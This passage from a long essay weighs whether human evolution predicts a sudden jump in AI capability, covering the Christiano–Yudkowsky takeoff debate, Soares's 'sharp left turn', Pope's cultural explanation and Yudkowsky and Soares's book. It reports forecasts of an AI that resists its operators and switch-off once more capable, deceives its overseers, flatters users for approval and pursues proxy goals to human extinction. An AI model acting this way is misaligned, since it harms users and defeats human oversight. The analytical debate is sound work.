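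Christiano could answer that sudden leaps are rare in the history of technology, even in fields that overlooked good ideas. Ngo thinks AI may be different because training determines most of the design details that engineers work out themselves in other fields. Researchers understand little about how trained networks work, so they may not notice what a network lacks. Computing power also keeps getting cheaper, and some ideas help more when more of it is available. If researchers find such an idea late, the jump will be larger than if they had found it early.

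Developers may also know which ability they want but be unable to train for it directly. They may instead train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope its skills carry over to others, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-3. In that case, aiming for usefulness does little to make progress smooth. But Ngo also gave a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in nature. An AI with a serious weakness can still be useful because people can do the parts of a job that it can't, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself. He concluded that Christiano's argument was plausible but far from fully convincing, and he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

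A commenter called Rohin defended Christiano with a hypothetical about learning mathematics. Suppose Rohin studies physics for years, then takes up abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity and learns it very quickly because of his training. A sudden jump would appear in a graph of his skill at algebra but not in one of his skill at physics. It would be odd to say that he had been overlooking algebra, since he had been trying to learn physics. In his view, AI developers could be as clumsy as natural selection and still make smooth progress, as long as they kept selecting systems for usefulness.

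Rohin was answering a comment in which Ngo had proposed a thought experiment where people breed monkeys, always choosing the ones that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until the monkeys build one. Rohin thought their progress would be much smoother than our ancestors' was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt. Most of their disagreement is about this prediction, which can't be tested because nobody can run the experiment.

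Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to the problem of neglect in November 2021. Yudkowsky imagined an investor who wants faster cheetahs. Humans could not outrun a cheetah until very late in their history, so the investor would have put money into muscles and tendons and ignored the human brain. Developers who reward whatever is profitable now might ignore the path to general intelligence in the same way. Christiano answered that the comparison leaves out the most important use of a half-finished intelligence, which is to speed up research. Early humans could not help natural selection design better animals, but a company can use a mediocre general AI for research, including research on AI, so it has a strong reason to invest in one.

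Events since then favour Christiano on this point. AI companies have invested heavily in general-purpose models and used them to help write code well before the models could do all of a programmer's job. Christiano did accept that neglected fields can produce leaps. In the September exchange, he attributed the sudden progress of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, to a large laboratory taking over a problem from individual programmers. But he expected AI to attract trillions of dollars before it could transform the world, which would leave few easy discoveries still to be made.

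### How much of the gap lies in individual minds

The chimpanzee comparison is most relevant to AI if individual human brains became much more capable. But part of the human advantage comes from growing up with access to what earlier generations learned. Fossil skulls show a brain's size but not its abilities, so psychologists have compared young children with living apes.

Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On tasks about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden objects, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. On social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration, the children succeeded about 74 per cent of the time and both kinds of ape roughly 35 per cent.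 They concluded that humans have special skills for dealing with one another, not simply more general intelligence than apes.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The children still had most of their mental development ahead of them, while the apes were between three and 21 years old. The tests may also be too crude. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found that the monkeys did about as well as the apes on most of them. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tests can barely distinguish a baboon from a chimpanzee, similar scores for chimpanzees and children do not show that they are equally good at physical problems.

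To study how groups build on a discovery, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, gave children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which released a better reward than the last. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two members reached the final stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and the others did not learn the solution from her. No capuchin reached it. The children taught and copied one another and shared their rewards.

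Other researchers later found that children could also reach the final stage alone, so their success was not due only to social learning. Chimpanzees can learn socially too. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner says the experiment doesn't show that chimpanzees lack cumulative culture altogether. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) studied 66 chimpanzees in two groups that had failed for three months to operate a puzzle box. After the researchers taught one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned to operate it.

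The experiments suggest that much of the human advantage lies in learning from others. But this talent is a feature of individual brains, and a fairly small biological change may have produced it. So the experiments don't refute the jump argument, although they make it less likely that our ancestors' ability to solve problems alone rose as steeply as their technology did.

### The same facts, opposite conclusions

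Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the importance of culture is a reason not to expect a jump. He calls the human lead over chimpanzees "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Other writers draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that if AI systems learn a lot separately before they become good at learning from one another, their progress could accelerate abruptly once they start to share what they know.

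Brain size can also support either view. Christiano once arranged insects, small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans in a series, with each step representing roughly ten times as much computing power. On that scale, humans look like the next regular step. If humans are compared only with chimpanzees, the difference looks like a sudden jump. The series is very rough, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human.

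Ngo's readers disagreed about what his question about simple changes implied. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader argued that if no simple change would make chimpanzees much better at culture, our ancestors must have crossed a sharp threshold, and AI probably will too. Rohin argued that a jump in AI is more likely if simple changes do exist, because developers are unlikely to stumble on a complicated one. Both arguments are reasonable, and choosing between them would require knowing how small changes in the design of a mind affect what it can do. We can learn little about that by comparing two species.

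### Smooth progress can be very fast

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. He defined it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, the economy doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

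Christiano also expects AI to speed up its own development. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, he described an AI that doubles the overall speed of AI research, then another doubling after six months and another after three months. If the first doubling took a year and the pattern never broke, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. This pattern follows the equation from the first section with r equal to 2, and its curve has no sudden jump. So Christiano can reject a discontinuity and still expect something most people would call an intelligence explosion.

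The jump argument therefore has more to do with the shape of a takeoff than with whether an explosion occurs, but the shape affects how much warning people get. Christiano thought that if some AI could improve itself explosively within a day, an earlier one could have done so within a month, and it would have appeared years before. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone, partly because regulations would keep earlier systems from transforming the economy. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander says that people who expect a slower takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance and work more on gaining influence over governments and companies. Christiano was not certain of his view, and thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that the economy would double in one year without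 first doubling in four.

### How smooth progress has been

In 2021 OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes programs. Christiano predicted a long series of coding assistants, each a little less bad than the last. He guessed that Codex's revenue would quickly reach somewhere below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he might be willing to bet on "literally anything else but that". Coding assistants did improve over many releases, much as Christiano described, but their revenue grew far faster than he guessed, reaching billions of dollars a year by the end of 2025.

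Later in 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a leap that contradicted Christiano's view. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games after very little practice. But by the best available estimate it needed about a quarter as much practice as its predecessor, and Christiano guessed that earlier programs had cut the practice needed by a factor of two to four each year. Yudkowsky conceded that the episode counted slightly in Christiano's favour.

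Broad measures of AI progress have risen steeply but fairly smoothly up to 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of the software tasks these systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially, and faster recently. Scores on individual tests are much more erratic, and some have gone from almost zero to almost perfect within a year or two.

A score can rise suddenly even when the ability it measures improves gradually. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete the task in 0.6 per cent of its attempts. If its reliability on each step rises to 99 per cent, it will succeed in 37 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent it will succeed in 90 per cent. This supports Christiano's belief that the underlying progress is gradual. But if the task is breaking into a power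 station's computers, the change will still feel sudden to the people who run the station. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that some part of any process is always continuous, but that the process's effects on the world need not be.

So far AI progress has been closer to the smooth path Christiano expected, but this doesn't settle the dispute. The world economy has come nowhere near doubling in four years, so the central part of his forecast remains untested. Yudkowsky's prediction is about an AI that crosses a threshold no AI has crossed before, and he could accept years of smooth progress before then.

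### Without the chimpanzees

*Takeoff speeds* asked for historical examples of a technology that leapt ahead once someone found a missing ingredient. In his commentary, Yudkowsky offered nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, and listed humans and chimpanzees twice. Without evolution, he still has the other examples, along with his argument that a feedback loop behaves very differently on either side of a threshold. These show that sudden leaps are possible. But most technologies improve gradually, and none of his other examples involves a general mind. Without the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, we should be considerably less confident that AI will make a discontinuous leap.

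Christiano's case for smooth progress would be slightly stronger without the analogy to evolution, because he brings up chimpanzees only to answer an objection. He would also still have his reason for expecting very rapid change, which is that AI will speed up AI research.

None of this helps to predict an AI's goals. Yudkowsky mentioned them only in passing, in November 2021, when he said that he too dismisses an example from evolution. Natural selection produced fairly kind humans, but he doesn't think that makes a kind AI any more likely.

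## Soares and Pope: whether evolution predicts a sudden jump in AI training

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how abruptly AI would become more capable, and mostly left its goals aside. Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) makes a single forecast about both. Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects some team to eventually build an AI that generalises very widely, meaning it succeeds at tasks quite unlike those in its training. It would master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. It would probably need no special training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for skill in rocket engineering.

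At the same moment, its alignment (the match between what it pursues and what its developers want it to pursue) would fail. An AI that had behaved well in training, even letting its operators switch it off, would start to resist them once its new abilities gave it new options. Soares calls this combination a "sharp left turn".

Soares writes of a "central analogy" with human evolution, but he uses it to support the claim about alignment. Apes couldn't reason about their genes, and they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Humans can reason about their genes, but instead of starting to treat food and sex as ways to spread them, they invented condoms. Soares is using evolution here to make a point about goals, and the next section covers why selection for fitness didn't produce minds that pursue it.

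Soares uses evolution to predict a sudden jump in AI capability when he answers an objection much like Christiano's, that a government or another large organisation would already have a slightly weaker AI and could keep a more dangerous one in check. He replies that in "the one real example of intelligence being developed", natural selection produced humans, whose machines soon beat every other animal on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He lists some usual responses to this argument, including that culture gave humans their lead and that AI can't gain from inventing culture again, but he says he is summarising his view rather than arguing for it.

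One commenter on the post asked whether raising a child is also a real example of developing intelligence. Children become much more capable over about twenty years, usually without a sudden leap in all their abilities at once. Much of the later dispute is about whether training an AI is more like the evolution of a species or the education of a child.

Soares also has an argument that doesn't start from evolution. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons share a logical structure. He compares good thinking to a well that an AI slides into if training pushes it far enough. Nothing similar pulls the AI towards the goals its developers prefer, since good thinking is useful for almost any goal. If he is right, an AI's abilities should eventually extend further than its good behaviour. But the slide could take ten years or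 a weekend, and Soares relies on what happened to humans to argue that it would be sudden.

A sharp left turn need not involve an intelligence explosion. In a footnote, Soares says that self-improvement is one way it could happen, but that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. He forecasts a sudden jump in how general an AI's intelligence is, whether or not the AI improves itself.

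### Learning that dies with the animal

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, accepts in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that humans went through a sharp left turn, and tries to explain it. He starts from Yudkowsky's 2008 observation that what an animal has learned is lost when it dies. The animals in a generation together take many billions of learning steps, but the genome changes only very slightly before the next generation starts learning again.

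Culture let humans keep some of this learning, so children had better material to learn from than the world alone could provide. Brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, with no sudden large improvement from natural selection, but before culture, most of the benefit was lost at each death.

To estimate how much learning had been wasted, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each person then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters a lasting store of knowledge, the store still gains the equivalent of 120,000 updates per generation. Pope rounds this to 100,000 and concludes that culture advances about that many times faster than biological evolution.

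The estimate is very rough. It counts updates without measuring what each one is worth, although Pope suspects that an update to a brain is worth more than an update to a genome. Also, much of what people learn, such as how to walk, was already known to the previous generation, so learning it adds nothing to humanity's store of knowledge.

The figure of one in ten thousand hides an assumption about memory too. Let Kₙ be what generation n knows. Suppose that each generation learns a fraction f of what its parents knew and discovers an amount a for itself. Then

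Kₙ₊₁ = fKₙ + a

and knowledge levels off at a/(1 − f). If f is 0.5, the total never passes 2a. If f is 0.9 the limit is 10a, and if f is 0.99 it is 100a. Only when f reaches 1 does knowledge keep growing. Pope's estimate needs a store that loses almost nothing once something has entered it, and a species that forgot 9,999 parts in 10,000 of everything it knew would get nowhere. So the human jump needed faithful memory as well as a large supply of learning. A gradual improvement in memory could have set it off, as in Ngo's example of skills that pass along chains of copying.

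### Why AI training has no such reserve

Developers who trained an AI the way evolution trained animals would start a network from scratch, let it learn for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and begin again. Gradient descent instead changes the network at every step, and the network keeps each change. Pope therefore thinks learning within a human lifetime is a better model for AI training than evolution, though he considers evolution such a poor model that being better than it means little.

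Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, agrees. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he compares the genome to the code a programmer writes to set up training. The two versions of the comparison lead to different expectations.

| In biology | If natural selection is like gradient descent | If learning in a lifetime is like gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training the AI | Researchers searching for better designs |
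| The genome | The trained network | The code that sets up the training |
| Learning in a lifetime | What the AI later works out for itself | Training the AI |

If gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, a much faster kind of learning might appear inside the AI and outpace its training, as human learning outpaced natural selection. But developers are already using the faster kind if gradient descent corresponds to the learning a person does within a lifetime.

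Developers do waste something when they train each new model from scratch. But Pope points out that each leading model uses several times as much computing as the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much computing as the newest, so reusing that work perfectly would add about 11 per cent. If the factor is three, it would add 50 per cent. He doesn't find it plausible that AI research has an untapped reserve of roughly a billion times what developers already use.

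He also looks for waste in the search for good designs. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that used between 1,000 and 10,000 times less computing, partly because trial and error on the full-sized model would have cost too much. Pope doubts that all the tuning used as much computing as the final training run. Researchers have also tried methods that, like evolution, put one learning process inside another. One method used between 10 and 40 times as much computing on the inner process, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner process.

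Pope says an AI would repeat the human jump for the same reasons only if a developer built a learning process with no reference to human values in its objective, gave it billions of times more optimising power than the process that supervises it, and then left it alone. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have to worry about fuel tank fires, but they can't learn about that risk from this company. He concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is missing from AI development, we should stop using evolution to forecast the pace of AI, even as an illustration.

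### What a precedent is worth once its cause is known

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest held by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and the prize prompted several replies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to dismissing a precedent merely because its cause is known and absent from AI. He thought this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, including many that sceptics about AI risk rely on. If a company that fitted landmine hubcaps had also built the world's best cars and dominated the market, he would take that as worrying evidence about how companies make decisions.

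Soares also asked readers to imagine that civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress to reach its present state, and that people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes. He argued that we would surely be less worried about AI in that case, so our actual history should make us more worried. Pope replied that such a world would contradict nearly all his models of how optimising processes gain abilities, and that he couldn't say what he would believe in it without many more details.

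Pope's better answer was that the human jump can't favour either view, because it was equally likely on both. If Soares is right that trained minds generally tend to jump, the human jump was almost certain. It was also almost certain if Pope is right about culture, even if no such tendency exists.

We can settle some of this with the odds from the first section. Let p be the probability that Pope has correctly identified a cause peculiar to evolution. Suppose that if he is wrong, humans would have jumped only if minds in general tend to jump. The human jump then multiplies the odds of a general tendency by 1/p. The table is for a reader who gives that tendency a 25 per cent probability before considering human history.

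| Confidence in Pope's explanation | Effect on the odds | New probability of a general tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Multiplied by 1.1 | 27% |
| 50% | Multiplied by 2 | 40% |
| 10% | Multiplied by 10 | 77% |

Mowshowitz is right that evolution remains some evidence unless we are certain of Pope's explanation. But a reader who is 90 per cent confident in that explanation should hardly change their mind about AI because of human history. The table also favours Soares, since even if Pope is wrong about culture, some other peculiarity of our ancestors could have caused the jump.

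Mowshowitz later accepted that if the human jump was certain enough to happen, there is no reason to cite it, and people should discuss the underlying mechanisms directly. But he thought most people find those mechanisms hard to see without the example. Evolution therefore helps explain the argument but adds no support for it. The more important disagreement is over whether Pope has correctly identified the cause of the jump.

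### What animals pass on

Jan Kulveit, a researcher in AI alignment, thought that Pope's account of evolution was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass on what they acquire during their lives. Parents teach and their young imitate them, mothers influence their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave their dams to the next generation. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10 per cent of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something with its hand and when it watches another do the same. Kulveit took this as a sign that monkeys can learn a great deal by watching. He asked why, if any species that learned from its parents stood to gain enormously, only one had gained so much.

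One reader answered that these channels are far weaker than speech. Seeing a dam doesn't teach an animal how to build a better one, and an animal that copies a movement may not learn what it is for. On this view, Pope should have said that animals pass on too little for each generation to improve on the last. Another reader thought that animals had already passed on as much as was useful to them, and that speech mattered because it let people share far more. For example, it let them learn how to fight a lion without having to fight one.

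Recent research on animals supports part of Kulveit's objection. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab out of the way and then pushing a red one. Opening the box gave the bee sugar solution, but moving the blue tab alone gave it nothing. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours over 12 to 24 days, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train bees to do it only by adding a temporary reward under the blue tab. They then paired trained bees with 15 untrained ones, which never received that extra reward, and five of the 15 learned to open the box. This shows that bees can learn from one another things that none of them seems able to discover alone. They may still lack cumulative culture, because people invented this trick and the bees didn't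 build on it.

Other animals do seem to build on what earlier generations learned. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) describes bighorn sheep that people moved to places where earlier herds had died out. The sheep didn't migrate at first, but over decades their spring migrations grew longer and they got better at reaching fresh grass on higher ground. In Japan, a young macaque called Imo began washing sand off sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953. Within ten years, macaques were also dipping the potatoes in seawater between bites, possibly for the taste. *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* (2026) cites a review of fifty years of research on the macaques, which concluded that they have cumulative culture "at least in a simple form".

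Not all biologists agree. Pairs of homing pigeons find better routes when researchers keep replacing the more experienced bird with a new one, which looks like progress over generations, although a single pigeon might eventually have found the same route. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) reports that simulated travellers improve their routes in much the same way without sophisticated communication or thought. It also lists four requirements for cumulative culture, which few cases in animals fully meet: individuals must introduce variations, others must learn them socially, performance must improve, and the process must repeat over generations.

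Even the disputed cases are a problem for Pope. Chimpanzees have been cracking nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years, so they can preserve a skill for millennia without developing technology like ours. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and with other ways in which parents affect their young. They concluded that neither cumulative change nor accurate transmission is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain our success. Human culture stands out for being open-ended, with no apparent limit on the kinds of things people can invent and pass on. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) adds that humpback whales' songs also spread between groups and become more complex, but whale culture doesn't go on from songs to inventions such as ships.

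Transmission still plays a large role in experiments with people. In one common kind, volunteers form a chain, and each tries to improve on a paper aeroplane or basket the previous person made. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) reports that improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk to one another, and when groups are larger. It also reports that people can improve a design without understanding why it works, as long as they copy the successful versions. Better transmission was probably part of what happened to our ancestors, even if it wasn't enough on its own.

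Kulveit offered several other candidates for the missing part. Our ancestors may have needed larger brains to outwit one another, or they may have become less aggressive and so better at working in groups. They may also have gained most from fire, which let them spend less energy on digestion. He also warned against inferring the cause from what is unusual about people today. Humans have evolved amid culture for perhaps ten thousand generations, so our talent for absorbing it may be a result of the change rather than its cause, much as a chihuahua's loyalty results from domestication.

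In the hypothetical example that is most awkward for Pope, Kulveit supposes that our ancestors could already pass on plenty of information, but that repeating a particular string of 128 bits exactly gave them a magic spell and a large advantage. Stumbling on the string would then have caused a very sudden jump, which nobody could have predicted by measuring how much learning went to waste. Kulveit did not claim that this happened, but he thought we don't know enough to rule out something like it. He was just as sceptical of people who draw strong conclusions about sudden AI progress from the same history.

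If he is right, confidence in Pope's explanation should be well below 90 per cent. But the human jump still can't support a confident forecast of a jump in AI, because AI development may not share its cause. Fire, one possible cause, has no counterpart in AI development. If the cause was open-ended thought, an AI might cross a similar threshold, or it might already have acquired that ability from human writing.

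### Whether Pope answered Soares

Some readers thought that Pope had refuted a claim that Soares never made. Soares expects trouble once an AI has intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", however it gets there. A human-level AI might reflect on its own training, find ideas that no human has had and deceive the people overseeing it. These readers thought a modest increase in ability could be enough to reach that point, without a steep rise or a reserve of wasted learning to draw on.

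Pope denies that such things suddenly begin at human-level ability. He thinks humans became so versatile because many generations of culture and science widened the range of what they could learn from, not because of a small change to the brain. If so, an AI should become more versatile as its training data covers more subjects, without a separate leap in generality. One reader objected that Pope should have stated the claim about the brain as his opinion, because nobody has observed whether a small change was responsible.

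This objection doesn't refute Pope's criticism of the evolutionary evidence. When someone suggested that slightly weaker AIs would come first, Soares appealed to a sharp bend in human abilities, and Pope's explanation, if it is right, removes most of the force of that appeal. Pope's explanation doesn't affect the argument about the well of good thinking. An AI could also become dangerous at around the human level regardless of how fast humans evolved.

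Byrnes objects more specifically that Pope explains only how people share ideas. In Byrnes's view, the growth of knowledge also involves producing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. A group of mathematicians could spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. They would need no new data, because people can judge whether an idea makes sense, discard it if it doesn't, and improve that judgement with practice. Byrnes expects an AI that can do all this in any subject to go far beyond existing human knowledge.

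Byrnes therefore doubts that the human jump was a single event caused by the arrival of culture. He thinks the next hundred thousand years would bring changes even more surprising than the last hundred thousand did. This also bears on the objection from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper that language brought gains which can happen only once. But his view suggests continuing acceleration more than a sudden leap, and he would bet that AI will acquire the missing abilities more gradually than in one training run, perhaps over a couple of years.

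### Reasoning models and learning during use

When Pope wrote, developers trained language models mainly to predict text. Since then, they have taught the models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a model that could only predict text, had it attempt problems and rewarded its successes, which was enough to make it reason step by step. Mathematics and programming suit the method because software can check the answers.

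Some readers of Pope's essay wondered whether reasoning models make AI more like evolution after all. While reasoning, a model tries ideas, detects mistakes and changes course, so something like learning happens within each attempt. The chain of reasoning usually disappears when the attempt ends, as an animal's knowledge does when it dies.

The resemblance is limited. Training can make a model more likely to repeat the individual steps that led to a right answer, whereas natural selection can't write an animal's experiences into its genome. The model also starts each attempt with everything it learned in training, while a newborn animal has to learn nearly everything again. Developers already pass on the results to other models, too. The final stage of the R1 recipe trained smaller models on the large model's reasoning, and Pope compares human culture to this kind of teaching.

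The history of reasoning models offers some evidence for thresholds in AI, independent of the comparison between apes and humans. Several sources cited by RLHF Book suggest that the method used to train them became practical only with models from about 2024, because earlier ones weren't good enough to benefit. Steady improvement in one kind of training thus made another kind suddenly worthwhile. The results were impressive, but broad measures of AI ability have continued to rise fairly smoothly, as METR's tests show.

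Learning during use is a closer parallel. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then starting another conversation to see whether it remembered. It didn't, although a person would have. Byrnes likewise wrote in January 2025 that the models then available could accumulate insights only within a single conversation or when their developers retrained them. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but software can check a proof, so a better test of Byrnes's view is whether AI can keep improving its judgement in subjects without such a check.

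An AI that works on a hard problem for days and then forgets how it solved it is somewhat like an animal without culture. Letting it keep what it learns, in notes or by adjusting its network, would unlock gains that Pope's argument about training leaves out. Those gains might be large, because thousands of copies of an AI could work on different problems and pool their results without the losses that limit human teaching. In the equation for knowledge across generations, f would be close to 1 from the start.

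But the reserve would probably be much smaller than the human one by Pope's measure. Suppose, to invent a figure, that people use a hundred times as much computing to run a model as its developers used to train it. Saving everything useful from that work would multiply the available learning by about a hundred, far less than a billion. Computing is a crude measure of what an AI learns, since one good idea may matter more than a million routine conversations. Even so, developers can measure how much an AI gains from keeping its notes and gradually let it keep more, and our ancestors could do neither. Predicting the size and speed of any jump would require those measurements, and evidence from evolution can't replace them.

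### Fast takeoff without the human example

Pope rejects evolution as evidence for a fast takeoff but says one is still possible. One route is for AI to do research on AI. He expects progress to speed up sharply around the time AI contributes more to that research than people do. The other is for AI to seek out training data that makes it more capable. To get better at bioengineering, for example, an AI might run experiments, analyse the results and train on them far faster than human scientists could.

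Both routes are feedback loops, and the first is Good's argument applied to modern research. Mowshowitz replied that they look much like the process Pope had just called irrelevant. An AI that improves AI resembles people working out how to educate one another, and an AI that gathers its own data resembles people writing books for their children. He asked why the acceleration should be any milder, given how many copies of an AI could work at once.

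Pope admits a vague similarity, but he expects a milder acceleration because neither loop would suddenly release a learning process thousands of times faster than the one before it. Human research is already fast, and AI would first supplement it and then gradually take it over. That is a reasonable argument against a proportional jump as large as the human one, but it is less reassuring about how fast research would actually move. If research that now takes ten years took one, the speedup would be tiny beside a factor of 100,000, but governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to react.

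In an exchange on Pope's essay, Byrnes suggested another route, which didn't depend on human evolution. Somebody might work out how to let general AI systems learn indefinitely on their own. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself, went from knowing only the rules to beating the best existing programs within days. Another participant, who also didn't need human evolution to make the case, answered that such a method would be just one more improvement in algorithms, with no special reason to expect it to arrive in one large step.

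Byrnes also thinks Pope overstates the importance of data. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and an AI with good judgement might make discoveries from published papers that nobody has analysed well. If so, the slow pace of laboratory experiments would hold back Pope's second loop less than he supposes.

Pope expects a takeoff by these routes to be easier to manage, because researchers can study both loops in existing systems before the loops become powerful. He considered eight methods of aligning AI and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected none of the advances to ruin any of the methods. Mowshowitz objected that methods that work on today's systems might fail on much more capable ones, as Soares had predicted. More tests on weak systems can only partly answer this objection.

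So the dispute over evolution affects what kind of takeoff to prepare for more than whether to expect one. Without the human precedent, Soares loses most of his reason for thinking that an AI's abilities will leap ahead in a single step, without slightly weaker systems appearing first as a warning. He keeps his argument that good thinking generalizes more readily than good goals. Pope gives evolution no weight but still identifies two ways AI progress could become very fast.

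## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: evolution as an argument about goals

Pope's account of culture bears on how suddenly an AI's abilities might grow, but much less on whether the AI would want what its developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares focus on that second question in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for the general public. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They use human evolution mainly to explain why such an AI would have the wrong goals, and they say little about an intelligence explosion.

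### Sweeteners and contraception

Our ancestors' taste for sweetness led them to nourishing food, although none of them knew what nutrition was. Sweetness was a proxy, easy to detect and usually found in food that helped them reproduce.

The proxy stopped working well once people were clever enough to get sweetness without nutrition. They refined sugar and later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides practically no energy. In the main example from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as retold in SuperSummary's guide, someone who knew only that natural selection had favoured energy-rich food might expect humans to love bear fat with honey and salt. But many people would rather have ice cream, which contains less energy and has to be frozen.

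Sex follows the same pattern. For nearly all of human history, wanting sex was enough to produce children. People then invented contraception, which lets them satisfy the desire without having the children that led natural selection to favour it. A man who cared only about spreading his genes would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but very few men do.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why natural selection produced urges like these instead of a desire to spread one's genes. Squirrels bury nuts because they feel compelled to. To do it as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring, a squirrel would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating, and squirrels had to get through winters long before any of them could have had such a brain. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water,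 and they ignore visible leaks that an experimenter has silenced. By the time human brains could understand reproduction, our ancestors already had a large collection of such urges.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, because it strengthens whatever makes a network's outputs score better at the time. If developers train a chatbot on users' approval, for example, it would give nearly the same answers whether it learned to help users or to win their approval, so the training data can't determine which of the two it learns. Yudkowsky and Soares think recent chatbots have learned something closer to winning approval, and that this is probably part of why some flatter users to the point of feeding their delusions.

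A very capable AI would have many more options than it had in training, just as humans gained options once they had chemistry and factories. Yudkowsky and Soares think its collection of urges would then lead it to pursue strange goals, with human extinction as a side effect. They predict that these goals would almost certainly not be ours, but they don't claim to know what they would be.

### Whether the book needs a sudden jump

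In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier complains that it gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends the idea. She considers the omission serious because the book also says that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. In her view, that follows only if the superintelligence is so different from earlier systems that studying them teaches us almost nothing. If AI improves continuously, even quite fast, she thinks we will get more than one try.

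*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* discusses the matter at more length online and answers its own question with "Probably." It repeats the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, and points out that our brains are only three or four times larger, while language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from the 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-2 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. It names AI that builds better AI as another possible threshold. But it says that thresholds matter little to the main argument, which requires AI to keep improving until it surpasses people and works whether that happens quickly or slowly. It calls a very fast takeoff "decently likely" and mentions it mostly as a reason to act early.

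Max Harms, who works with both men at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same point in a reply to the review. Collier answered that she had been careless: her earlier drafts had distinguished an intelligence explosion from a fast takeoff and a discontinuity, but she had published "the most extreme formulation", which she now agreed was inaccurate. She still thought the book's argument needed a radical discontinuity between the first AI with general human-level ability and the systems before it. She wrote that without one the case for catastrophe might be plausible, but she could not see how it could be certain. She would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high.

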